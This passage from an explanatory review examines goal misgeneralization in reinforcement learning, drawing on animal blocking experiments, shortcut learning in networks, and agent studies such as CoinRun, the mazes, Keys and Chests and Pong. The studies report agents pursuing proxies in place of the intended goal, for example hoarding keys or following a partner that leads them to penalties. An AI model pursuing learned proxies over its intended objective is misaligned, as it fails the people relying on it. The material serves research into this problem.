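An early proxy blocks later ones less completely in a policy than in a predictor. It delays them for a long time but does not shut them out, because the total that controls the fork has no fixed upper limit and keeps growing slowly as long as the agent makes occasional mistakes. Suppose the agent learns from the corner alone until the total is 4, then begins to see the cheese. The average update is now about 14 times smaller than at the start, and the cheese receives a fifth of any further growth. Starting from zero weights with a learning rate of 1, the total takes about 50 average updates to reach 4 and about 280 more to reach 6. At that point the cheese contributes 0.4 and the corner 5.6.

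### Evidence from animals and people

Pearce and Bouton describe the experiment that made blocking well known. Leon Kamin gave rats a shock after one signal, then gave the same shock after that signal and a new one together. The rats learned very little about the new signal. Siegel and Allan report a related result in people, in which Gluck and Bower asked volunteers to diagnose imaginary patients from their symptoms. One symptom was equally likely to mean a common disease or a rare one, but volunteers who saw it diagnosed the rare disease more often. A simple network trained by the delta rule made the same mistake. In such a network, a symptom's weight depends on what the other symptoms already predict as well as on how often the symptom itself has occurred with the disease.

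When cues share one error, they can also weaken even though reward still follows them. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, illustrates this with work by Lattal and Nakajima, who taught rats separately that a light and each of two sounds meant food. They then presented the light together with one of the sounds, followed by the same food pellet as before. Each cue had a strength near 1, so together they predicted about twice the food that came. The error was therefore about −1, and both cues should have weakened. The rats responded much less to that sound afterwards but continued to respond to the other. Two proxies that a learner picks up separately should likewise weaken each other when a later task presents them together for the same reward.

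Rescorla calls his own rule oversimplified and "demonstrably incorrect in many ways". His later experiments suggested that the strengths of two signals rewarded together sometimes change by different amounts, although a shared error requires equal changes. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed instead that each signal has its own error, and that animals attend less to signals that predict poorly. Pearce and Bouton find evidence for both explanations of blocking and think it probably has several causes.

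Researchers also dispute how reliably blocking occurs. Maes and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 15 experiments. Seraganian (2022) replied in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* that their methods may explain the failures, citing the salience and independence of the cues, the repeated tests and the single control procedure. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* found no blocking when healthy adults learned to navigate a virtual water maze. All the landmarks were visual, and some recent theories predict little or no blocking between cues of the same kind.

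These doubts matter for Udell's baby because weak blocking between similar cues would allow more proxies. They matter less for an artificial critic, because its programmers wrote the update rule, so we know that the error is shared. We are still uncertain which features the critic uses, since a deep network learns its features and their weights together.

### Which features networks prefer

Most experiments on this question use supervised learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on ordinary test data but fails under different conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, which was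 lower for moons because they were smaller. It used location, and its answers were no better than guesses when they moved the stars and moons.

The network used only one of the three features that predicted the label perfectly, which seems to fit the single-proxy account better than Udell's. Location was also very easy for this network to compute, because it received the raw pixels and could add up the brightness of two quarters of the picture and subtract that of the other two. Recognising a shape anywhere in the picture takes much more computation. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. The network's preference for location therefore depended on its architecture and was not arbitrary.

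In one anecdote, rats learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. At first they seemed to be using the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The story comes from a personal communication, without published data, but it shows how a learner can use a feature that the experimenter never considered.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of features that earlier experiments had mixed. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often than that, then made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal. They compared how much each network relied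 on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier did, since that classifier also makes some use of the shortcut.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In tests where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong, deeper networks relied on it more than shallower ones did. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, showed the same bias when it could classify pictures by the colour of either a circle or a square. It relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive.

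In photographs of birds, the bird itself was the best predictor of the label, indicating it 99% of the time. The classifiers still relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat. This makes it hard to forecast proxies from correlations in the training data alone, because two features with the same correlation with reward can affect the trained network very differently.

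Linear networks, which can only add up weighted features, showed relatively little of this bias, and Hermann and colleagues prove that in theory they have none. In the example of the corner and the cheese, however, a linear policy gave the stronger signal four times the influence. The results differ because in their experiments each feature varied on its own and was sometimes wrong when the other was right. Such data determine the best weights, and a linear network can give a faint feature a larger weight to compensate. The corner and the cheese always coincide, so the data don't determine the weights, which depend instead on signal strength. Hermann and colleagues' proof also concerns how a network's output over the training data changes as a feature becomes more available, not what the network does when two features conflict.

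Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that even linear networks can favour a shortcut when most training examples share it. They used the neural tangent kernel to break a network's output into components that are learned at different speeds. The remaining error in each component shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and κ is larger for components that more of the data share. If the shortcut's κ is ten times the intended feature's, the intended feature's error is still at 63% of its initial value when the shortcut's has fallen to 1%.

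Longer training does not always even this out. For groups of examples whose centres lie in directions at right angles to each other, they show that the influence of a group on the trained network is

f m/(σ² + f m²)

where f is the group's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average scatter within groups. Suppose two groups with the shortcut each make up 47.5% of the data, two groups without it each make up 2.5%, and m is 1. With a scatter of 0.1, the influence of each common group is 0.83 and that of each rare group is 0.20. With a scatter of 0.001, the two figures are almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. Real examples vary a good deal within each group, so the common groups should keep their advantage.

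This is compatible with the result of Hermann and colleagues, because they count as bias only the reliance beyond what the best classifier would show, and the network in Lim and colleagues' formula is the best linear fit to lopsided data. Lim and colleagues also studied image networks, using one dataset in which a small corner patch appeared in 95% of the images of digits from 0 to 4 and only 5% of those from 5 to 9. The fastest-learning components of the network responded to the patch.

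All of this concerns networks trained on fixed examples with correct labels. A reinforcement learner gets its examples from its own behaviour and may go a long time without a reward. The agents in the maze with the yellow line had a similar choice, between colour and shape, but they learned from rewards instead of labels.

### When to expect many proxies and when one

If several features agree in every training episode, how many become proxies depends on how the network combines the features. Suppose ten faint features of size 0.5 always agree with the corner. In the linear policy, each feature's credit is proportional to its squared size, so when the contributions total 4, the corner contributes 1.14 and each faint feature contributes 0.29.

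Now suppose that each weight is the product of two parameters in series, as in a very simple two-layer network, and that each parameter starts at 0.1. The update to each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so a weight grows faster as it gets larger. When the corner's weight has grown by a factor of 300, the weight of a feature half the corner's size has grown by a factor of only about 17, the square root of 300.

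| Network | Corner | Ten faint features together | Goes to the corner when all ten point the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.14 | 2.86 | 15% |
| Two parameters in series | 3.12 | 0.88 | 90% |

Both networks have the same features and training data. The first has learned many proxies, and the ten faint ones together outweigh the corner, while the second has mostly learned the corner. This example uses only multiplication and addition, so it doesn't explain the effect of nonlinearity that Hermann and colleagues found, but it shows one way depth can concentrate credit.

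The same network can also produce the single random proxy that Udell names as a rival hypothesis. When two features are equally large, their weights grow by the same factor and keep their initial ratio. If one weight starts at 0.01 and the other at 0.0001, they end at 3.96 and 0.04. Another training run with different starting values could give the other feature the larger weight. In the one-layer policy, the two features would share the credit almost equally despite such a small initial difference.

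Cues that sometimes appear apart behave differently. Suppose a third of rewards follow a red disk alone, a third follow a rustling wrapper alone, and a third follow both. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each cue settles at about 0.67. Fully training the red disk beforehand does not change these final values, because wrapper-only trials still produce an error that only the wrapper can correct. Udell's blended tasks also present cues both together and apart, which supports his view that such tasks increase the number of proxies.

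The gate itself can have the same effect on a simple learner. The delivery robot earned a reward only when four independent conditions held, each with a probability of 30%. A linear critic can't represent "all four at once", so its best fit divides the credit among the conditions, giving each a weight of 0.027. When all four hold, it predicts a reward of only 0.08, although the reward is certain. This gives Udell's word "dumb" a definite meaning, at least for a linear learner.

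A network with a feature that detects all four conditions together does not need the other cues. If that feature has a weight of 1 and the other cues have no weight, the error is zero in every episode. Any weight on another cue causes an error whenever that cue appears without a reward. If all the weights are updated from the same error, and there are enough of these episodes, the other cues lose their weight. Nonlinear networks may keep relying on an easily available cue for longer, as they did with the birds' backgrounds.

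## Experiments in which a place, a direction or a colour stood in for the reward

The examples in the last section began with a fixed list of features. A deep network forms its own features, so to learn which ones it relies on, experimenters have to change the game and watch what the trained agent does. Langosco and colleagues did this with games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels so that agents can't succeed by memorising a route. They describe their results as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

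### Three games with two possible goals

Their agents learned with PPO from screen pixels, by default over 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. CoinRun is the coin game from the first section, in which the agent also has to get past enemies and obstacles. When the experimenters moved the coin from the right-hand end to a random reachable spot, the agent generally ran past it.

In Maze I, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese, which was in the upper right corner of every training maze. The corner was the proxy, and the mouse still went there when the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere.

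In Maze II, described earlier, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. In 102 trials, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

In all three games, pursuing either candidate goal earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they retrained with other random seeds. This suggests that the network and the algorithm were consistently biased towards one goal, though later work on Maze II complicates that interpretation.

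### The policy and the critic learned different proxies

The coin in CoinRun always lay beside a tall wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or turned back.

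The critic had learned a different proxy from the policy. The experimenters compared its predictions on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. It predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run where the agent could pass through the wall, the critic's prediction peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The policy then kept moving the agent into places where the critic predicted less reward.

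This can happen because the critic affects the policy only during training, and no training level had anything beyond the wall to reveal the disagreement. After training, the policy chooses actions without the critic. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to different inductive biases, meaning that the two parts tend to learn different solutions when the data allow several. This may be because the policy has to pick an action, and moving right is a good choice almost everywhere. The critic has to predict how much reward is still to come, which depends on the dangers left before the coin, so it needs some sign that the end of the level is near.

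The policy and the critic learned different proxies in the same training run, although they shared most of their visual processing and learned from the same rewards. An agent that used this critic to plan would presumably have stopped at the wall.

### Whether the coin had any pull

The CoinRun policy may not have ignored the coin completely. An agent that can't see the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this estimate.

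If rightward movement were the agent's only proxy, seeing the coin should have made no difference. The many-proxy agent from the first section would show a small difference, because it was weakly drawn to the coin but usually followed its stronger preference for going right.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and explained the gap differently. Armstrong and a co-author worked at the company Aligned AI, and the paper promotes a proprietary method for solving the problem. Their standard agent took the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude baseline that only moved right, sometimes jumping, took it in 55.50%. They think the 3.63-point difference probably came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely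 while the coin lay in view behind it.

That explanation fits their baseline, which had no skill at avoiding hazards, but it may not fit the baseline of Langosco and colleagues. If their policy that could not see the coin otherwise played like the trained agent, both would have survived equally well, and the gap would have to come from seeing the coin.

The agent trained with the proprietary method watched unrewarded test levels, formed two hypotheses about the goal, and received one bit of human feedback on which was right. It then went back for coins it had passed, and took the coin in 71.70% of levels. The standard agent's advantage over the baseline was therefore less than a quarter of this agent's, even if none of the standard agent's advantage came from avoiding hazards.

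The CoinRun results therefore fit an agent with either a single dominant proxy or a dominant proxy and a weak second one. Running the same agent through the same levels with the coin visible and invisible would better distinguish these two possibilities. The comparison should count only levels where reaching the coin requires a detour.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In Maze II, the agent often could not see both objects. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* traces this to shrinking the picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

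This makes the 89% figure weaker evidence of a preference but does not fully account for it. Suppose an agent had no preference, went to the visible object when it could see only one, and chose at random otherwise. It would take the gem in 50% + (80% − 50%)/2 = 65% of mazes.

The experimenters then built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, in which both objects were visible. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. The agents in each group of 100 differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels.

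After training on a yellow line, most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the green line and others still chose the gem.

The likely reason is that the agent receives colour as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects appear as follows.

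| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (rewarded in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the red channel can't detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. If it learned to use the green channel instead, it can detect both objects and may choose the line for its shape. An apparent preference for shape over colour can therefore depend on which channel the network happened to use.

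Tests on black backgrounds partly confirmed this. Agents divided about evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

Colour does not explain all the results. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have responded to shape as well as colour. The experimenters also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one colour channel, and expected no misgeneralization. When these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again divided about evenly, and the experimenters could not explain why.

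Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. At that rate, an experimenter who trains ten agents has a 2% chance of seeing this preference.

The agents that relied on one channel nearly fit the single-proxy account, since retraining with another seed could change which one they used. The agents that used both channels fit Udell's account better. The same training procedure produced both kinds of agent.

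### Preferences across hundreds of choices

A test with only two objects can show which feature an agent prefers, but it reveals little about the other features. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave each agent many more choices. They trained twelve agents in small mazes, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents on a second object to produce another 96. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

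For each agent, they gave every object a score and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), which has the same form as the rule for the fork in the first section. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. The agents' choices among unfamiliar objects were therefore fairly consistent, although training had given them no reason to rank those objects.

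Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Maze II. Brown and Young attribute this to the known biases of convolutional networks. Picture size may also explain part of the difference. The largest mazes in Maze II had 25 squares across a 64-pixel picture, leaving two or three pixels per square, too few to show much shape. Brown and Young used 128 pixels for an eight-by-eight maze. But picture size can't explain all of the difference, because colour also determined many choices in the simplified version of Maze II, where the shapes were visible.

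Features of the first object kept their value after training on a second object, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained much less than it would have without the shared one. This resembles blocking in animals.

Brown and Young built a model of this, inspired partly by Rescorla's work. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises those values until the sum approaches a fixed target. If all feature values start at zero and are learned at the same rate, each training stage splits the remaining shortfall equally between the object's two features. The values below are for a target of 4.

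| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After training on the red cross, a red ring already has a value of 2 because it is red. The shortfall is 2, so red and ring gain 1 each, and the ring ends with half the value it would have gained from the second stage alone. The cross keeps its value because the second stage never involves it.

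In the full model, agents can learn different features at different speeds, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted 57 shared parameters to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a little of the overall variation.

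Brown and Young's results are the closest to Udell's prediction. They found that colours and shapes from different training stages can all influence one network. Because they scored each agent separately, this finding can't be the result of averaging over many agents with one proxy each. The main weakness is that they trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, so they can't say how much a different seed would have changed the agent's preferences.

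Independent groups have reproduced the main behaviour seen in CoinRun and Maze II. The preference for colour over shape, however, varies with the colours used, the random seed and probably the size of the objects on the screen, so it has not held up as a general rule.

### Agents that followed a partner or kept collecting shields

The proxy can also be another agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order if the partner disappeared.

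The experimenters then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and received repeated penalties, scoring far worse than an agent that moved at random.

This is better evidence against reward-seeking than CoinRun provides, because the agent could observe its past rewards. It had the information it needed to change course but did not use it. However, it had never met an unreliable partner in training, so it had little reason to check whether this one was reliable. The algorithm had also trained it to predict the partner's relative position, which probably made the partner especially easy to use as a cue.

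The other two reinforcement-learning cases take place on small grids. In Monster Gridworld, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each apple and lost 1 each time a monster caught it. A shield earned nothing, but it destroyed the next monster to collide with the agent. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps did not do this, because it had experienced periods with no monsters left.

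In Tree Gridworld, the agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It learned and acted in one continuous run. While it was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no reward for a long period, before learning to leave some standing.

The experimenters interpret this as the agent pursuing "chop as fast as possible" instead of "chop sustainably". A simpler explanation is that the agent had not yet experienced the consequences of overcutting. Either way, fast chopping stopped being correlated with reward because the agent had improved. This is the opposite of policy confounding, in which an agent's increasing skill strengthens a correlation.

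The experimenters acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so those examples are poor evidence of how common it is. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, because another team had built it for a different purpose.

### Pong and other Atari games

In Pong, two paddles return a ball, and a player scores when the other misses. The unmodified game contains a proxy for the ball's height, because the built-in opponent keeps moving its paddle towards that height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the paddle and the ball while a random agent played.

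They noticed the problem after building agents whose policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about objects and the distances between them. The tree for Pong was based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the tree agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play.

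Performance also dropped when the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after each return, which suggests that the unfamiliar look of a screen without a visible opponent was not the only cause. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the tree agents' inputs, the agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so tracking the ball had been possible all along. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle was the more reliable signal because the game draws the ball with a flicker.

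Maps of what the network attends to had not revealed this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent followed the ball. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), similar maps of a strong Pong agent showed it attending to little besides its own paddle. The experimenters concluded that it had adapted too closely to one opponent, but they could not tell from the maps which cue it used.

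*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), which used a custom version of Pong, had also suggested that agents relied on the opponent's paddle. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often won with the full 21 points, but they did no better than random play against a person or an opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached. They could also have failed because they had learned a shot that worked only against the opponent they trained with. The agents in *Does DQN really learn?* (2022), for example, perfected a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. Hiding the opponent avoids this problem because the opponent's play doesn't change.

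In Pong, the agent needs to know the ball's position to score, and the paddle is a proxy for that position. The agent chooses its actions based on the paddle, so it has internalised the proxy. But the agent can no longer play competently once the paddle is hidden, so this is not goal misgeneralization.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for the same weakness across Atari games. They changed values in the games' memory to make the games easier, or at least no harder, for people. For example, they stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road.

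They compared agents with more than a hundred volunteers on fifteen games. After practising the original game, people improved on thirteen of the modified versions and clearly got worse on only one, a new maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep learning algorithms, lost more than half its performance on ten of the fifteen, and the others lost more. Across a larger set of modified games, IMPALA's average was still higher than that of expert humans.

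Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The falling scores show that the agents depended on something the modification changed, but not what it was. An agent that has never seen a stationary car may have no useful response to one, whereas people have a lifetime of experience with roads. The Pong experiment is more informative because the experimenters identified the cue, removed it and showed that the agent could play without it.

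### How closely these games match the hypothesis

Udell's hypothesis concerns rewards that depend on complex conditions, and most of these games have simple ones.

| Experiment | What earned reward | Agreement between proxy and reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | reaching a coin | complete, by design |
| Maze I | reaching cheese | complete, by design |
| Maze II and later object mazes | reaching one kind of object | complete, by design |
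| Monster Gridworld | collecting apples, with a penalty for being caught | partial, by design |
| Following a partner | visiting spheres in the right order | complete while the partner was present |
| Pong | getting the ball past the opponent | indirect, through a 99.6% correlation with the ball's height |

An agent loses no reward by following a proxy that agrees with the reward in every training level. These experiments therefore show that agents can adopt proxies when conditions most favour doing so. They don't show how often agents adopt a proxy that sometimes fails during training, although Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Most of the experiments also distinguished between only two or three candidate features, so they could not have found dozens of proxies in one agent.

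Pong comes closer to having a demanding condition for reward, since to score, an agent has to hit the ball near the edge of its paddle and send it where the opponent can't reach. Delfosse and colleagues found that a random player took about 2,230 steps on average to score its first point. When they added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, points came about every 820 steps, and the trained agents no longer relied on the opponent.

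This fits the idea that a reward with demanding conditions encourages proxies. But the added reward also pointed directly at the ball, which could have been enough to remove the proxy however rare the points were. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary only the number of conditions on the reward and keep the available features the same, which none of these studies did.

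## Experiments in which a step towards the reward became a goal

In the coin game, the right-hand end of the level was just where the coin happened to be. In Keys and Chests, a maze game that rewards an agent for opening chests, holding a key is one of the conditions for reward, so an agent that ignored keys would never earn any.

### Keys and Chests

Matthew Barnett suggested the game in 2019, and Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) built it by adapting a maze game from Procgen. Their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is an earlier version of the one by Langosco and colleagues.

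The agent picks up any key it touches and opens a chest by touching it, which uses up one key. The training mazes had two chests for every key. The test mazes reversed this ratio but kept the same rules and reward.

A maze with k keys and c chests offers at most min(k, c) rewards. In training, c = 2k, so the maximum is k. Each extra key makes another reward possible, while extra chests only shorten the walk. In the test, k = 2c, so the maximum is c and half the keys are useless.

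In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. It could neither reach nor use the displayed keys, which suggests that the look of a key was enough to attract it.

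Koch and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Keys and chests may both have attracted the agent, as Udell would expect. The description also fits a single proxy, because an agent that wanted only keys would still open some chests by walking into them.

The evidence consists of observed behaviour and average rewards, without counts of keys collected or chests opened. The average reward was much lower in the test than in training, but this drop is hard to interpret by itself because chests were scarcer in the test and the agent had to travel further between them. The detours and the attempts to reach the inventory are better evidence that keys attracted the agent.

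Unlike in the coin game, the training rewards could distinguish the proxy from the rewarded outcome. The agent picked up keys throughout training and received no reward at those moments, which showed that keys are worth nothing in themselves. However, training never included a key with no chest left to open.

An agent can hoard keys without mistaking them for the reward. It may have correctly learned that picking up a key leads to reward in the training mazes, and then applied this where it was no longer true. Some people would call that a new goal and others an outdated estimate, but in both cases the agent has internalised the proxy.

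### The cost of collecting every key first

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version, with a maze of 13 by 13 squares. Most of their training mazes held 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes held 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ended when the agent had opened as many chests as the maze allowed, or after 128 steps. If it opened m chests, at steps s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, its return was

γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + … + γ^(sₘ−1), with γ = 0.999.

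Suppose the agent needs 10 steps to reach each key in a training maze and 5 to reach a chest. In a test maze, it could open the three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, and collecting the seven surplus keys first would take 70 more steps.

| Maze | Order | Chests opened at steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | each key, then a chest | 15, 30, 45 | 2.91 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | all keys first | 35, 40, 45 | 2.89 |
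| 10 keys, 3 chests | only the keys it needs | 20, 40, 60 | 2.89 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | all keys first | 90, 110 | 1.81 |

Collecting all the keys first reduces the agent's return by about 1% in training and 37% in the test. Most of the loss in the test comes from the time limit, which ends the episode before the agent would open the third chest at step 130. With no limit, the return would be 2.69, a loss of only 7%.

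A 1% difference in return does little to correct the habit during training, especially when the maze's layout changes the return by more than that from one episode to the next. In some mazes the habit even helps because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a short detour to pick up several keys is worthwhile if it lets the agent open later chests sufficiently sooner.

Their agents also collected too many keys. When training consisted almost entirely of mazes with few keys, the agents did well on those mazes but earned less than they could have where keys were plentiful. The experimenters measured how many keys the agents carried on average. An agent never needs more than three in the test mazes, so a larger number suggests that it gives keys too much priority. Across the training mixtures, agents that carried more keys tended to score worse on chests.

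The agent could have picked up some of those keys by accident. About a quarter of the squares are walls, and 10 of the roughly 127 open squares hold keys. An agent that crossed 40 different open squares without looking for keys would pick up about three. Barnett had suggested separating accidents from detours by checking which of two hand-programmed agents the trained agent resembles, one that takes the best route for keys or one that takes the best route for chests.

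In the game that Koch and colleagues used, keys in the inventory looked like keys in the maze, so the agent may have collected too many keys because its network confused the two. In this version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent five separate grids of ones and zeros, with the keys in the maze on one grid and the keys it held on another. Their agents still collected too many keys, so the behavior does not depend on that confusion.

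The agents could have done well in both kinds of maze by going to the nearest key when they held none and to the nearest chest otherwise. In the training example above, this rule earns slightly more than collecting all the keys first. However, to follow it, an agent has to check whether it has a key before choosing a target. An agent that heads for the nearest key, and opens whatever chests lie on its way, can skip this check and lose little reward as long as chests are plentiful.

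Agents trained only on mazes with many keys and few chests also failed to reach high scores on the opposite kind, mazes with few keys and many chests. Perhaps they had never needed to search for a key. If so, both groups had learned habits suited to whatever was scarce in training, and neither had learned to plan according to how many keys and chests remain.

The shields in Monster Gridworld were also a means to an end, although the agent could earn apples without them. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that in testing, the agent trained on short episodes shifted somewhat from shields towards apples, but less than an agent trained on 200-step episodes did. A learned attraction to a means can therefore weaken when circumstances change, without further training, and still reduce the agent's reward.

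### Why a limited learner might pursue the step

Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys partly because keys are less sparse than rewards. The agent needs a key to open each chest, so it always collects at least as many keys as it opens chests, and early in training it can collect many more.

Suppose an untrained agent finds a key in 40% of episodes and then reaches a chest in half of those. The chest gives a reward of 1, so the agent earns the reward in 20% of episodes. Once the critic has learned these rates, it predicts a return of 0.2 at the start and 0.5 after the agent picks up a key. Without discounting, every pickup produces a temporal-difference error of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, which strengthens the actions that led to the key, even in episodes that end without a reward.

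A learner that waited until the end of the episode and compared the outcome with the same baseline of 0.2 would get +0.8 after half of its pickups and −0.2 after the other half. The average is again +0.3, but half of the updates wrongly discourage picking up the key. The critic's prediction at the key gives the agent a steadier and earlier signal.

The more conditions a reward depends on, the more common a step towards it is relative to the reward itself. Keys are only twice as common as rewards in this example, whereas the delivery robot, which had four conditions to meet, had the right parcel about 37 times as often as it earned a reward.

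As the agent improves, it uses nearly every key it picks up in the training mazes, so keys and rewards become about equally common. The relative frequency of keys may explain why an agent learns to seek them early on, but not why it continues to do so. The 1% penalty seems to explain that better.

Pursuing a nearer outcome can also help an agent that plans but can't look far ahead. Suppose it considers only the next 10 steps, the nearest key is 8 steps away, and the nearest chest is 6 steps beyond the key. If it values only opened chests, every plan it can consider scores zero, so it has no reason to choose one direction over another. If it also values keys, it walks to the key, and the chest is then within range. An agent that could look 14 steps ahead would gain nothing from valuing keys.

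Finding the best order is demanding. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the highest possible return in each maze by having a program check every sequence in which the agent could collect three keys and open three chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, there are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ordered choices of three chests, and 5 ways of interleaving the two so that a key always comes before the chest it opens, which gives 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 sequences per maze. A rule such as "get keys" avoids nearly all of this work and comes close to the best result in the training mazes.

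Ideally, the agent would stop collecting keys once it had enough, but it does not need to learn this if keys are always scarce. Koch and colleagues expect proxies to be more likely when the true reward is hard to predict without them, and suggest that a larger network may be less prone to the problem because it can model the true reward better. Udell similarly restricts his hypothesis to simple learners. The effect of network size is still a conjecture, because these experiments did not compare the hoarding agents with larger ones on the same mazes.

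Koch and colleagues compare the game to human evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, but people mostly pursue things that used to help them do so, such as food, friendship and love. A taste for high-calorie food was useful when such food was scarce, but often leads to obesity now that it is plentiful. Similarly, keys in the game lost their value when they outnumbered chests.

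The comparison is imperfect because the taste for rich food is largely inherited. It is part of the reward system with which a person starts learning, so a means to an end has become part of the reward itself. The agent, by contrast, acquired its interest in keys while training on a reward that did not depend on them.

### Rewards that confuse means with ends

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study reward functions that treat a step towards the goal as a goal in itself. Designers often introduce this mistake deliberately, by rewarding useful intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster. Marklund and colleagues show that in some environments this produces the worst possible behaviour, even though it may seem only to encourage the agent to work through the task as a person would.

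They write r for the true reward in each situation and V* for its value, meaning how much more reward than the long-run average an optimal agent can expect to collect from there on. A key in a training maze has no reward but high value. A mistaken reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale or a constant shift,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

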